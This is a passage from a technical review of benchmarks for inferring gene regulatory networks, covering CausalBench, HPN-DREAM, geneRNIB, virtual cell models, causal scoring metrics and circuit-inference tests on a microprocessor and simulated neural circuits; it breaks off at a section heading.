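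Repeating an experiment removes only the errors that vary from one experiment to the next. The retina datasets mixed many types of cell. In the earlier example, two unrelated genes correlated at 0.5 because both were more active in one of two cell types. With 20,000 cells per dataset, the correlation measured in each would fall between about 0.49 and 0.51, so the false link would appear in both networks. The blood datasets were separated by cell type and their networks overlapped about as much as the retina networks, so mixed cell types aren't the only possible cause. Stages of the cell cycle and differences in how deeply each cell was sequenced could also create the same false links in every dataset.

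Low overlap between networks is just as hard to interpret. It may reflect a real biological difference, such as T cells that behave differently in two groups of cancer patients, or an unstable method. Even a method that is accurate on average can be unstable. On BEELINE's synthetic networks, the three most accurate algorithms each had about 44% to 52% of their top edges in common between simulated datasets, compared with about 77% for the less accurate PIDC and PPCOR.

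Reproducibility is therefore best used to screen out unreliable links. If a link disappears when someone repeats the experiment under the same conditions, a biologist has little reason to test it. A link that reappears probably reflects a real statistical relationship between the two genes, but that relationship may not be regulation.

### Different methods on one dataset

Agreement between methods would be more convincing if their errors were independent. In DREAM5, the errors differed enough for averaging to work well. In BEELINE, a benchmark on single-cell data, however, different algorithms gave substantially different networks for the same real dataset, and averaging them did not consistently beat the best single method.

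The three best methods agreed on the developmental models, but this may partly reflect shared errors. GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 are closely related, and the inferred networks commonly included false direct links between genes that were actually connected through an intermediate gene.

McCalla and colleagues compared the top 5,000 edges from each pair of methods. Agreement depended heavily on the dataset and was lowest on the two smallest. PIDC and plain correlation often gave similar networks despite their different mathematics, while kNN-DREMI usually gave a different one, even though it uses mutual information as PIDC does. In DREAM5, by contrast, methods of the same type tended to make similar predictions. Someone who wants a diverse set of methods for averaging should therefore compare their outputs on the data at hand rather than rely on the methods' types.

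PIDC's networks often resemble correlation networks, which also matters for interpreting its good scores. PIDC is meant to discount a relationship that a third gene can explain. If its network still looks like a correlation network, either few relationships are of that kind or the data are too noisy for PIDC to recognise them. The second explanation is quite likely, given the earlier measurement-noise example, in which a false link kept a partial correlation of 0.37.

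### Rankings under a change of test

Developers often cite a method's place in a ranking as evidence that it has learned real biology. Using data from human kidney, lung and immune cells, Kendiukhov measured how often two methods switch order in the ranking when the details of the test change.

| What changed | Pairs that reversed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 34 of 106 | 32.1% | 24.0–41.5% |
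| Tissue | 26 of 135 | 19.3% | 13.5–26.7% |
| Set of candidate edges | 22 of 135 | 16.3% | 11.0–23.4% |
| Rules for matching gene names | 0 of 165 | 0% | 0–2.3% |

Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs. Kendiukhov confirmed this for changes in the candidate set by shuffling the scores 5,000 times, which gave an average of 50%. He did not repeat the calculation for the other changes, but 50% is a sensible baseline for them too. The observed disagreement rates are all lower, so the rankings contain real information. The rates correspond to Kendall's rank correlations of about 0.67 for candidate set, 0.61 for tissue and 0.36 for reference, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

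How stable the ranking is between tissues depends on which edges count as candidates. When every pair of genes was a candidate, 4.4% of comparisons reversed between tissues. The rate rose to 22.2% when the regulator had to be a known transcription factor, and to 31.1% when the target also had to be a known target. The ranking was therefore most stable in the least useful test, since the narrower candidate sets are more realistic.

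Some of the figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests. Six methods make only 15 pairs, and the study counts each pair several times, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Only four of the six are real methods, leaving two random baselines. If the real methods reliably beat the baselines, most reversals must have been between real methods. In the extreme case, all 22 reversals in the candidate-set test would fall among the 54 comparisons between real methods, a rate of 41%. The reference-network result comes from immune cells alone. Its highest rate, 42.9%, involves a reference labelled "Beeline GSD", which appears to be BEELINE's model of gonad development and would be a strange standard for immune cells.

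Kendiukhov also asked why rankings reverse when the candidate set changes. He wrote the gap in score between two methods as *b* × *g*, where *b* is the share of candidates that are true edges and *g* is the gap divided by *b*. In every reversal, the change in *g* worked against the original order, and the change in *b* never did. He presented this as evidence that reversals come from real changes in the methods' relative ability. But *b* is always positive, so the gap can change sign only if *g* does, and the finding about *g* would hold for any data. The finding about *b* means only that the share of true edges never fell in these cases, as expected when narrowing the candidates to known regulators and targets removes mostly false pairs.

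McCalla and colleagues tested more methods and more species, and their results support the main conclusion. The methods' rankings were fairly consistent across datasets but varied more with the type of reference. The researchers ranked the methods once against ChIP data and once against the effects of altering regulators. The two rankings correlated at 0.55 by number of predictable factors, 0.41 by accuracy on the top 5,000 edges, and only 0.07 by AUPR. A method's AUPR against ChIP data is therefore almost no help in predicting how it ranks against the effects of altering regulators.

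Kendiukhov recommends testing methods with at least two references and two sets of candidates, and reporting how often the methods' ranking changes. This would reveal fragile claims with little extra work, but it would not show which reference is closer to the truth. A method can also rank first in every test simply because it captures co-expression well and all the references give higher scores to methods that do.

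## Tests that use deliberate perturbations of genes

In theory, raising or lowering a gene's expression shows the direction of regulation, because any gene that then changes must lie downstream. Biologists can now do this to hundreds of genes in one experiment, and the results show which genes respond to which. It is much harder to tell whether a response is direct. Methods designed to identify direct effects have mostly scored no better on real cells than a simple comparison of averages.

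### A held-out drug instead of a reference network

*Inferring causal molecular networks* (Hill, Heiser and colleagues, 2016) describes the HPN-DREAM challenge, which tested networks against a perturbation the teams had not seen. These were signalling networks rather than gene regulatory networks. Cells pass signals along chains of proteins, many of which switch one another on or off by attaching phosphate groups. The organisers measured about 45 of these phosphorylated proteins with antibodies, so the teams did not have to infer protein activity from mRNA.

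The data came from four breast cancer cell lines, each exposed separately to eight stimuli such as insulin, giving 32 "contexts". For most contexts, the teams received measurements over four hours from untreated cells and from cells given one of three drug treatments, each blocking one or more signalling enzymes. They had to submit a separate network for every context, with a confidence value for each directed edge.

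The organisers held back the data for one more drug, which blocks the enzyme mTOR. In each context they listed the proteins whose levels changed significantly under this drug. They then followed the arrows from mTOR in each submitted network to list the proteins it should influence, and calculated an AUROC for how well the two lists matched. The measured changes take the place of a reference network. A protein that merely correlates with mTOR should not respond when the drug blocks mTOR, so a network that puts it downstream scores lower.

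*Prophetic Granger Causality to infer gene regulatory networks*, which describes the approach behind the winning entry, reports that the organisers evaluated 73 methods. Twenty-two teams beat chance in at least a quarter of the contexts, and eight did so in at least half. The best team had a mean AUROC of 0.78, and a network averaged over all the submissions reached 0.80. Hill and colleagues conclude that causal inference may be feasible in mammalian cells, using "feasible" to mean only significantly better than chance.

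The second-place entry was a "prior" network, built from existing biological knowledge without using the protein data. The winning entry combined the same network with a regression on the data. Another team combined it with a different analysis and came 43rd, so a poor analysis can cancel the benefit of a good prior. When Hill and colleagues averaged the teams' prior networks, the result scored 0.79, almost the same as the average of all the full submissions. In these well-studied cancer cells, the new measurements added little to what biologists already knew.

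The teams that used no prior knowledge provide better evidence that the data were informative. The best of them had a mean AUROC of 0.71. One such method, FunChisq, also won a companion task on simulated data, in which the organisers had hidden the proteins' names. Among teams without priors, scores on the real and simulated tasks had a correlation of 0.68, so success on simulated data carried over to living cells better here than it had for several methods tested on the DREAM5 data. The averaged prior did relatively badly in some contexts, such as several stimuli in the cell line BT549, and the submissions based on data improved on it most in contexts like these.

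The test has two weaknesses besides its dependence on a drug that blocks only mTOR. It covers only what lies downstream of mTOR, and it does not distinguish direct from indirect effects. A network in which mTOR acts on protein A and A acts on protein B scores the same as one in which mTOR acts on both directly. The teams also received weekly feedback on their scores during the contest, and there were too few drugs for the organisers to keep a second one in reserve. The top scores may therefore be slightly too high.

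### Perturb-seq and CausalBench

Perturb-seq can run such tests on hundreds of genes in a single dish. A biologist prepares a mixture of guide RNAs, short molecules that each match one gene, and delivers them so that a typical cell receives one. The guide leads a CRISPR protein to the matching gene. In a knockout experiment, the protein cuts the gene. In CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), a version that can't cut binds the DNA and blocks transcription. The biologist then sequences each cell's mRNA along with a tag that identifies its guide. Cells whose guides match no gene serve as controls for all the perturbations.

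*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) builds a benchmark from two CRISPRi datasets, one on K562 leukaemia cells and one on RPE1 retinal cells.

| Cells | Total cells | Control cells | Silenced genes | Average cells per silenced gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K562 | 162,751 | 10,691 | 622 | About 240 |
| RPE1 | 162,733 | 11,485 | 383 | About 390 |

They kept only perturbations that changed the expression of at least 50 genes, had at least 25 usable cells and lowered the target's mRNA by at least 30%, where this was measured. They also removed individual cells in which the target's level was above its 10th percentile in control cells. Dropouts weaken this filter. If a gene reads zero in more than 10% of control cells, the threshold is zero, and a cell can pass even though the gene is active, because its mRNA was not detected.

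A fifth of the cells were held out for scoring. For every predicted edge from gene A to gene B, the first score compares B's levels between control cells and held-out cells where A was silenced. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the average amount values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If silencing A lowers B by 0.5 in every cell, the distance is 0.5. A network's score is the mean distance over its edges, so higher is better.

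To calculate the second score, the false omission rate, Chevalley and colleagues drew random pairs of genes with no path from the first to the second in the predicted network, then found the share in which silencing the first gene significantly changed the second. A lower score is better, but the test has a 5% error rate, so even a perfect network would score about 0.05.

The four tested methods that used both perturbed and control cells did no better than the eight that used only control cells. GIES, the version of GES that takes perturbations into account, did not beat GES itself. The top three methods on both datasets were GRNBoost, which ignores perturbations; the naive variance-sorting method from Reisach and colleagues; and DCDI-G, which fits neural networks to perturbed and control cells together.

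Most of the causal algorithms were also too slow to run on all the genes, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups, ran these algorithms on each group separately and pooled the results. This puts the algorithms at a severe disadvantage because they cannot propose links between genes in different groups. If 600 genes are split into 20 groups of 30, only about 5% of all pairs fall within a group. Any regulator outside the group also becomes a hidden common cause. The poor scores therefore reflect computational limits as well as any fault in the causal reasoning.

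### A difference in means

The developers then held a contest to find methods that made better use of the perturbations. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, report that the new entries clearly improved on the old methods. One of the best, MeanDifference, is very simple. For each silenced gene A and each other gene B, it subtracts the mean expression of B in control cells from the mean in cells where A is silenced, then ranks the pairs by the size of the difference. This is close to the knockout rule that would have done so well in DREAM3.

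BetterBoost ranks pairs mainly by a statistical test of the same comparison and uses GRNBoost's scores to break ties. Guanlab's method trains a classifier on average expression levels in control and perturbed cells, using strongly correlated pairs as examples of true links. SparseRC, the best of the methods based on a causal theory, fits a linear network without loops and assumes that only a few genes in each cell start the changes seen in the others.

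| Method | K562 distance | K562 omission rate | RPE1 distance | RPE1 omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanDifference, top 1,000 edges | 0.590 | 0.170 | 0.712 | 0.122 |
| MeanDifference, top 5,000 edges | 0.442 | 0.143 | 0.384 | 0.078 |
| Guanlab, top 5,000 edges | 0.386 | 0.138 | 0.350 | 0.072 |
| BetterBoost | 0.447 | 0.165 | 0.611 | 0.115 |
| SparseRC | 0.357 | 0.165 | 0.318 | 0.114 |
| DCDI-G | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.188 | 0.135 |
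| Variance sorting | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.114 |
| GIES | 0.155 | 0.183 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| GRNBoost | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

This table suggests that perturbations help. MeanDifference uses only perturbations, and even with 5,000 edges its mean distance is more than three times GRNBoost's on both cell lines. But the table casts doubt on the value of the extra modelling in methods such as GIES and DCDI.

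Even that conclusion needs care, because MeanDifference and the first score are nearly the same calculation. When silencing A shifts the whole distribution of B, the Wasserstein distance equals the absolute difference in means. MeanDifference picks the gene pairs with the largest differences in one set of cells, and the benchmark then checks whether those differences are still large in other cells from the same experiment, with the same genes silenced. A high score shows that the effects are reproducible. HPN-DREAM set a harder task, because no team had data on the mTOR drug.

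Reducing the number of silenced genes makes CausalBench more demanding in the same way. With perturbation data for only a quarter of the genes, MeanDifference's distance on K562 cells fell by 32% for its top 1,000 edges and by 43% for its top 5,000. SparseRC's distance fell by 18%, and its omission rate of 0.164 was then the best of any method. A model of the whole network can still provide some information about genes that nobody has silenced, for which a difference in means can't be calculated.

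### Indirect effects that count as hits

Both CausalBench papers acknowledge that the scores do not separate direct from indirect effects. Chevalley and colleagues expect direct effects to be stronger on average, which would make the distance a rough guide to directness. In the three-gene example, where A affects B and B affects C, both with an effect of 0.8, lowering A by two standard deviations lowers B by 1.6 and C by 1.28. The false edge from A to C therefore scores lower than the true edge from A to B, but higher than a direct link elsewhere with an effect of 0.5, which would score 1.0. A method could raise its mean distance by replacing that true edge with the false one.

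Indirect effects are also common in these data. The worst omission rates on K562 cells are about 0.18. If the networks with these rates are no better than random at identifying affected pairs, about 18% of all pairs show a significant change, or roughly 14% after correcting for the test's false positives. Each silenced gene would then affect about 85 of the other 621, far more than most genes could plausibly regulate directly. CausalBench also does not restrict regulators to transcription factors, so many of its edges could not be direct regulation in the sense of a protein binding near its target.

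A guide RNA that silences an unintended gene creates a different kind of false hit. Suppose the guide for A also silences D. D's targets then change in every cell that carries the guide, including the held-out ones, so links from A to D's targets look strong and reproducible. Holding out cells protects against chance findings but does not detect systematic errors like this one.

### A newer test with known answers alongside real ones

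Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested six methods on simulated cells as well as real ones. This helps to separate failures of the methods from flaws in the scores, since the true links in the simulation are known. They used a score that combines precision *P* and recall *R*, with more weight on precision:

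F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

On networks of ten genes with accurate measurements, AVICI, a neural network trained in advance on simulated networks, scored 0.92 and DCDI scored 0.90. MeanDifference scored 0.80, GIES 0.76 and GRNBoost2, the only method that ignores perturbations, 0.53. GRNBoost2 got the direction of many edges wrong, and MeanDifference added false edges where regulation was indirect. With clean data and few genes, perturbations helped as theory predicts, and the best causal methods outperformed the simple comparison in MeanDifference.

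The advantage depended on large samples and clean data. AVICI and DCDI were competitive only with thousands of cells (about 2,800 for ten genes and 4,400 for forty), and DCDI did not finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50 genes. When Sprengel and Velten added the noise and dropouts of real sequencing to the forty-gene networks, the simple MeanDifference method did best, with an AUPR of 0.62. AVICI had reached 0.83 on the same kind of network without noise. On ten genes with the same noise and dropouts, however, GIES did best, finding 92% of the true edges with a precision of 75%.

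The real data came from melanoma cells in which an earlier team had used CRISPR to target 248 genes. After quality checks, 221 genes remained, with 3 to 435 cells each (160 on average). On a favourable selection of 40 genes, MeanDifference again scored highest, and several methods scored close to random. With all 221 genes, the most similar pair of networks shared only 4.8% of their combined edges, so at most one network in any pair can be mostly right, and possibly neither is.

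As in CausalBench, the main scores compare perturbed cells with control cells and so favour MeanDifference. Sprengel and Velten also ran a slightly more independent check, using the levels of 17 proteins in the same cells instead of mRNA levels. MeanDifference still did well. This suggests that it detects real effects on the cell rather than quirks of the mRNA readings, although the effects may be indirect.

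### What it costs to subtract indirect effects

A method that wants only direct links has to remove the part of each effect that passes through other genes. In a network without feedback, let *G* hold the direct effects and *T* the total effects that perturbations reveal, with ones on its diagonal. Then

T = I + G + G² + … = (I − G)⁻¹, so G = I − T⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix. For three genes this comes down to simple arithmetic. The direct effect of A on C is the total effect minus the effect of A on B times the effect of B on C. In the chain that is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, and in the feed-forward loop it is 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.30. Hidden common causes do no harm here, for the reason given earlier.

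The subtraction combines the errors of all the measurements. Suppose each knockdown lowers its target by one standard deviation and there are 160 cells per silenced gene, the average in the melanoma data. Each total effect then has a standard error of about 0.08. The loop's total effect of 0.70 is nearly nine standard errors from zero, so it is easy to detect. Its direct effect of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.11, which puts it less than three standard errors from zero. This example has only one intermediate gene, and with hundreds of genes there are many more errors to combine. A method that skips the subtraction has the easier task of detecting total effects, and it isn't penalized if the score accepts indirect effects as correct.

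Weak effects take many cells to detect, even without any subtraction. Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations half the time takes about 100 perturbed cells at the usual 5% significance level. With a strict correction for testing all 386,000 pairs of K562 genes, it takes about 700, nearly three times as many as the dataset has per gene. If a guide lowers its target by half a standard deviation instead of two, every effect is a quarter of the size and takes 16 times as many cells to detect.

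The usual remedy is to assume that the network is sparse. Brown and colleagues did this in 2025 when they applied inspre to K562 cells. The method takes the estimated effects of the silenced genes on one another and looks for a sparse network of direct effects that would roughly reproduce them. Gardner and colleagues used the same strategy on a much smaller scale, with nine bacterial genes. *From Knockouts to Networks* (Pinna, Soranzo and de la Fuente, 2010) reports that moving likely shortcuts down the list substantially improved the predictions of its DREAM4-winning method. Schaffter and colleagues, as noted earlier, found no significant gain from this step, though neither group disputes that the predictions owed most of their accuracy to the knockout data.

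### geneRNIB and the advantage of correlation

CausalBench covers two cell lines from one kind of experiment. *geneRNIB* (2025) is a broader benchmark that began with ten inference methods, five datasets and eight measures. It found that simple models with few assumptions often beat more complex ones. Methods based on correlations in gene expression did better than methods that also used existing databases or had been pre-trained on large collections of cells.

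This sounds like the CausalBench result, but the simple methods are of different kinds. MeanDifference compares cells in which a gene has been silenced with control cells. A correlation network needs no perturbations and its links have no direction, so its success on tests that use perturbation data is more surprising.

The measures may explain part of it. According to geneRNIB's documentation, one of them fits a model that predicts a gene's expression from the expression of the regulators a network proposes for it. In the earlier example of two genes with a correlation of 0.8, X predicts 64% of the variance in Y whether X regulates Y, Y regulates X, or a hidden factor drives both. A network that proposes X as Y's regulator could therefore get the same score in all three cases, although it would be right only in the first. The three cases can give different results in perturbation data, because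 silencing X breaks its link to the hidden factor, but only in the cells where X itself is the target.

The documentation also describes a "positive control" meant to show how well a network could do. It is a correlation network, computed from the same perturbation data that the benchmark uses for scoring. If correlation sets the upper limit, it is not very surprising that other correlation networks come close to it. Another measure uses the Wasserstein distance after perturbations, as CausalBench does. This measure is a better test of causation, though it has the same difficulty with indirect effects.

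The benchmark has since grown, and geneRNIB's *Leaderboard* lists eleven datasets, five of them from experiments that silenced, activated or overexpressed particular genes. Most of the others involve drugs, immune signals or a flu vaccine, which perturb the cell without having a single known target gene, and two are purely observational. The leaderboard ranks the methods on every applicable measure in each dataset, takes one median for the two datasets that include chromatin and another for the nine with expression alone, and averages the two medians. This stops the larger group from dominating, but gives the two chromatin datasets, one of them observational, half the weight in the final order. Because the final score is built from ranks, a method gets the same credit whether it leads by a wide margin or a trivial one.

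### Forecasting a response without finding the network

Many biologists would settle for a model that predicts what happens when they silence a gene, whether or not it gets the network right. HPN-DREAM tested this kind of prediction in a separate task, in which teams predicted protein levels over time under drugs they had no data for. Two of the three top-ranked teams averaged the values in the training data. Hill and colleagues attributed this partly to a shortcoming of the error measure, but similarly simple methods have since done well against far larger models.

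The newer models, often called virtual cell models, are deep neural networks that predict how every gene's mRNA will respond to a perturbation. Their developers propose them as substitutes for laboratory screens. Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber found in 2025 that the models then available predicted the response of individual genes no better than simple linear baselines.

Averages and linear models are hard to beat because many perturbations have similar consequences. Suppose 70% of the variation in responses comes from a pattern that nearly every knockdown produces, such as slower growth, and 30% is specific to the silenced gene. A model that always predicts the common pattern explains 70% of the variation but contains no information about what any particular gene does, so a network inferred from its predictions would give every gene the same targets.

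Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, passed the predictions of four virtual cell models to four network algorithms (GIES, inspre, PC and NOTEARS), using the K562 and RPE1 data and one other K562 dataset. STATE, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute, significantly outperformed a sparse linear regression trained on control cells alone, but GEARS, CPA and Geneformer did not. The 2025 finding that such models do not beat linear baselines therefore no longer holds for every model.

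STATE's F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally, was 0.462. A precision of 35% and a recall of 68% would give the same F1, so the score alone doesn't support Alwani and Wang's claim that more than half of the real edges were unrecovered. It does show that the network misses many real edges, includes many false ones, or both.

They trace the failures to models that predict similar, widespread and overly large effects for different perturbations. To see how much effect size mattered, they replaced the predicted values with real ones of the same rank, which gives the predictions the right distribution. This closed only about 40% of the gap. The rest lies in how genes change together, which is the information a network algorithm needs.

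Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *PerturBench*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that no type of model clearly outperformed the rest and that simpler models were generally competitive. *A Systematic Comparison of Single-Cell Perturbation Response Prediction Models*, which covers nine models, 17 datasets and 24 measures, reports that foundation models frequently beat simpler methods, but that their predictions tend to drift towards the population average. Models that captured the overall expression profile well often missed the specific effects of the perturbed genes, and vice versa. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a deep model appears to outperform simpler ones.

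Predictions might still be useful for filling gaps. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model that predicts the outcome of knockdowns missing from an experiment. Adding these predictions to the real data before running the best CausalBench methods significantly improved the false omission rate. This is encouraging because those methods depend heavily on having every gene silenced. But a method can also lower its false omission rate by accepting more edges, as MeanDifference did when it went from 1,000 to 5,000. The improvement therefore does not show that the added edges are direct, or even that most are correct.

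### Scoring a network by the effects it implies

Where a reference network exists, a score can still take account of causation. The structural Hamming distance, a standard measure, counts missing, extra and reversed edges equally. The structural intervention distance (SID) instead counts the ordered pairs of genes for which someone using the inferred network would miscalculate how changing the first gene affects the second. A reversed edge at the top of a cascade can therefore increase the SID much more than one at the bottom.

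Neither measure considers whether a regulator activates or represses. Sato, Scutari and colleagues (2025), in *Practical causal evaluation metrics for biological networks*, give the example of a gene A that represses B, which activates C. Raising A should lower C. A network with the same arrows but two activations predicts the opposite, which could be disastrous for someone choosing a drug target, yet both older measures rate it as perfect. Their sign-augmented version adds a second term for each pair:

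sSID = Σ [(1 − λ) × (SID error) + λ × (sign error)]

Each error is 0 or 1, and λ is normally 0.5. A sign error counts only when the reference gives a known sign for the total effect. In simulations that reversed the signs of up to half of the edges, the two older measures stayed at zero while sSID rose steadily, as its definition guarantees.

The choice of measure can change which algorithm looks best. On simulated networks of ten genes, a different algorithm scored best on each of the Hamming distance, SID and sSID, although the same algorithm scored best on all three for networks of 30 and 70 genes. The best algorithm also depended on the measure for expression data from lung tumours. Sato and colleagues also show that, for prostate tumours, the network with the best sSID score was the best at predicting which tumours were advanced. This is weak support for a causal measure, because a network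 can predict tumour stage from associations alone.

Databases usually record the sign of a link but not its strength, and signs alone can't always determine a net effect. If A raises C by 0.4 through B and lowers it by 0.1 directly, the net effect is positive, but a weighted version of the measure averages the signs of the two routes and gets zero. Sato and colleagues also had to remove feedback links from their reference pathways, and any other errors in those pathways carry over into their approach.

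Perturbing two genes at once, as in the earlier example of changing A while holding B fixed, could test directness without any reference. HPN-DREAM and CausalBench both scored networks on single perturbations because there are too many pairs to test. The 622 silenced genes in the K562 data form about 193,000 pairs, which would take some 31 million cells at 160 cells per pair.

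## Recovering the known wiring of a microprocessor and of simulated neural circuits

Neuroscientists face much the same problem as biologists who study gene regulation. They can record many neurons at once but seldom know which ones are connected. *Toward reliable machine learning models for neural circuit inference* notes that correlations between neurons often reflect indirect effects or shared input. These also cause cascade and fan-out errors in gene networks. Two pairs of researchers tested neuroscience's methods on systems whose wiring they knew and whose activity they could record in full.

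### A games processor as a test animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the silicon under a microscope, traced 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulator accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, recording the state of every transistor. Each time a transistor switched from off to on, they treated it as a "spike", the electrical pulse of a neuron.

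The researchers already had the chip's wiring and wanted to know whether the usual analyses would lead to the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that make the registers (small stores for numbers) and an arithmetic unit carry it out. That is a harder goal than a correct list of links, and only one of their analyses was a form of network inference.

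In the removal experiments, the researchers forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This had no effect for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200 and stopped only one for 186. The transistors in the last group perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game needs at start-up and the others do not, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

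The removals did correctly identify which transistors affect which games, but it would be a mistake to treat such an effect as the transistor's function. The test was also cruder than necessary because it recorded only one yes-or-no result per game. The simulator could have shown how every other transistor responded to each removal, much as Perturb-seq measures thousands of genes after each perturbation.

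The analyses that used only recordings were misleading in other ways:

- **Tuning curves.** Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to brightness, but none of the five they present is directly involved in setting it. Probably both varied with the stage of the game, which would make the stage a hidden common cause.
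- **Correlations.** Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet many switched together far more often than independent ones would. Weak correlations can add up in this way. If every pair correlates at just 0.02, the total activity of 64 equally variable units has 2.3 times the variance it would have if they were independent.
- **Regional rhythms.** Activity averaged over parts of the chip oscillated much as brain recordings do, but the particular frequencies were by-products of the computation.
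- **Dimensionality reduction.** They described all 3,510 transistors' activity as a mixture of six patterns over time. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both matches were correct, but they explain little about how the chip computes.

The analysis closest to gene network inference was Granger causality, which links X to Y if adding X's past to Y's own past improves the prediction of Y. Jonas and Kording applied it to the average activity of five regions of the chip. It correctly identified that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results) and that the decoders affect the status bits. But for Donkey Kong it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. The inferred map therefore depended on the game, although the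 wiring was the same.

Even the microprocessor's full wiring diagram didn't give the researchers the explanation they wanted. A clustering algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into several "types" according to their connections, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. A perfect map of a gene network could likewise leave biologists without an explanation of how the network works.

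### Is a chip a fair substitute for a brain?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some listeners accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Unlike the 6502, which a small team designed to exact specifications, brains evolved, have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and change their connections as they learn. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic and agreed that it is unclear whether current methods could ever reveal how the brain computes.

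Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from chips to brains requires caution, but argue that the chip should be the easier case because it has one type of part, no randomness and far fewer modules. Redundancy supports their argument, because removing one part reveals less when another can replace it.

Sejnowski's point about software is harder to answer. The same chip can run any program, so a transistor may not have a function specific to any one game. He argues that in the brain, the software is the hardware. Evolved parts can be quite specialised, as the lac repressor is for lactose, so removing one may be more informative than removing a transistor.

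The choice of behaviours also made the task harder, because the games were only starting up, with nobody playing them, and each involved many operations at once. Jonas and Kording say that removals would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and that someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Both suggestions are sensible, but they require the experimenter to have a good idea of what to look for.

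### Removing several parts at once

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, responded to the transistor experiment by removing parts in combination from a network of 19 artificial neurons that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had produced the network's wiring, which partly answers the objection about designed systems. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people.

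Of all the single parts removed, the connection from neuron 0 to itself caused the most damage, yet removing neuron 0 altogether, with all 11 of its connections, did almost no harm. Neuron 0 stands for "no action". One input excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without the self-connection, the input dominates and the player freezes, but if the input is removed too, the player works again.

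To deal with such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it back, taken over every possible order of adding the parts. Suppose the network scores 150 with the input but not the self-connection, and 300 in every other case. Adding the input first lowers the score by 150, and adding the self-connection then raises it back to 300. If the self-connection is added first, neither addition changes the score. The averages are +75 for the self-connection and −75 for the input. Removing only the input would not have changed the score, so single removals would have missed its harmful role.

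The actual network behaved this way, with the input receiving a large negative value. Single removals gave a misleading ranking, though it had appeared to have independent support because the removals that hurt performance most also disrupted the correlations between neurons most.

Gene knockouts have a similar weakness because a second activator can hide the loss of the first, as the fan-in errors in DREAM3 showed. Some of the 1,565 apparently dispensable transistors could be backups of this kind. But the chip has 6.2 million pairs of transistors, and larger combinations are far more numerous, so a researcher could test only a sample. Shapley values also rank parts without showing what they do. Fakhar and Hilgetag worked out the mechanism by examining the activity of the few neurons that the ranking had identified.

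### False connections in strongly recurrent circuits

Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete asked a narrower question, closer to gene network inference, about whether neurons' activity reveals which of them are connected. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits...* (2020) describes their simulated circuit. The neurons form a ring, and each has the same pattern of connections to the others, shaped like a Mexican hat with a central peak and a dip on either side. A single number, *r*, multiplies the strength of all these recurrent connections, so Das and Fiete could strengthen the feedback without changing the wiring diagram.

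With weak connections, the circuit behaves like a sensory one. At medium strength it amplifies its input, and at high strength it behaves like a memory circuit, producing its own patterns of activity. With strong connections, many unconnected neurons were highly correlated, and a wide range of inference methods reported connections between them. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) stresses that this bias remains however much data there is, even if the recording includes every neuron, so hidden neurons can't be the cause. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes the bias to a mismatch between the circuit's true dynamics and the statistical model the method assumes.

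A simpler ring shows why feedback makes a mismatch so damaging. Suppose each cell's activity decays at rate 1, and each cell receives *w* times the activity of each of its two neighbours plus its own random input. Cells two places apart are not connected. If the readings are perfect, the partial correlation between two cells, given all the others, is exactly *w* for neighbours and zero for every other pair. Now suppose the readings contain noise with half the variance of the true activity, and the analyst ignores it.

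| | Weak feedback (*w* = 0.1) | Strong feedback (*w* = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, neighbours | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Correlation, two apart | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Partial correlation with noise, neighbours | 0.067 | 0.290 |
| Partial correlation with noise, two apart | 0.002 | 0.074 |

Relative to the activity, the mismatch is the same size in both columns, but the false link is over 30 times stronger in the second, and slightly stronger than the real links in the first. With strong feedback, roughly 700 independent samples would give an even chance of accepting the false link at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 750,000 with weak feedback. In both cases, more data makes the error more likely, as in the earlier three-gene chain with a noisy middle gene. Das and Fiete's mismatch concerned the dynamics rather than the readings, but extra samples can't correct a wrong model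 of either.

### Disturbing the circuit before recording it

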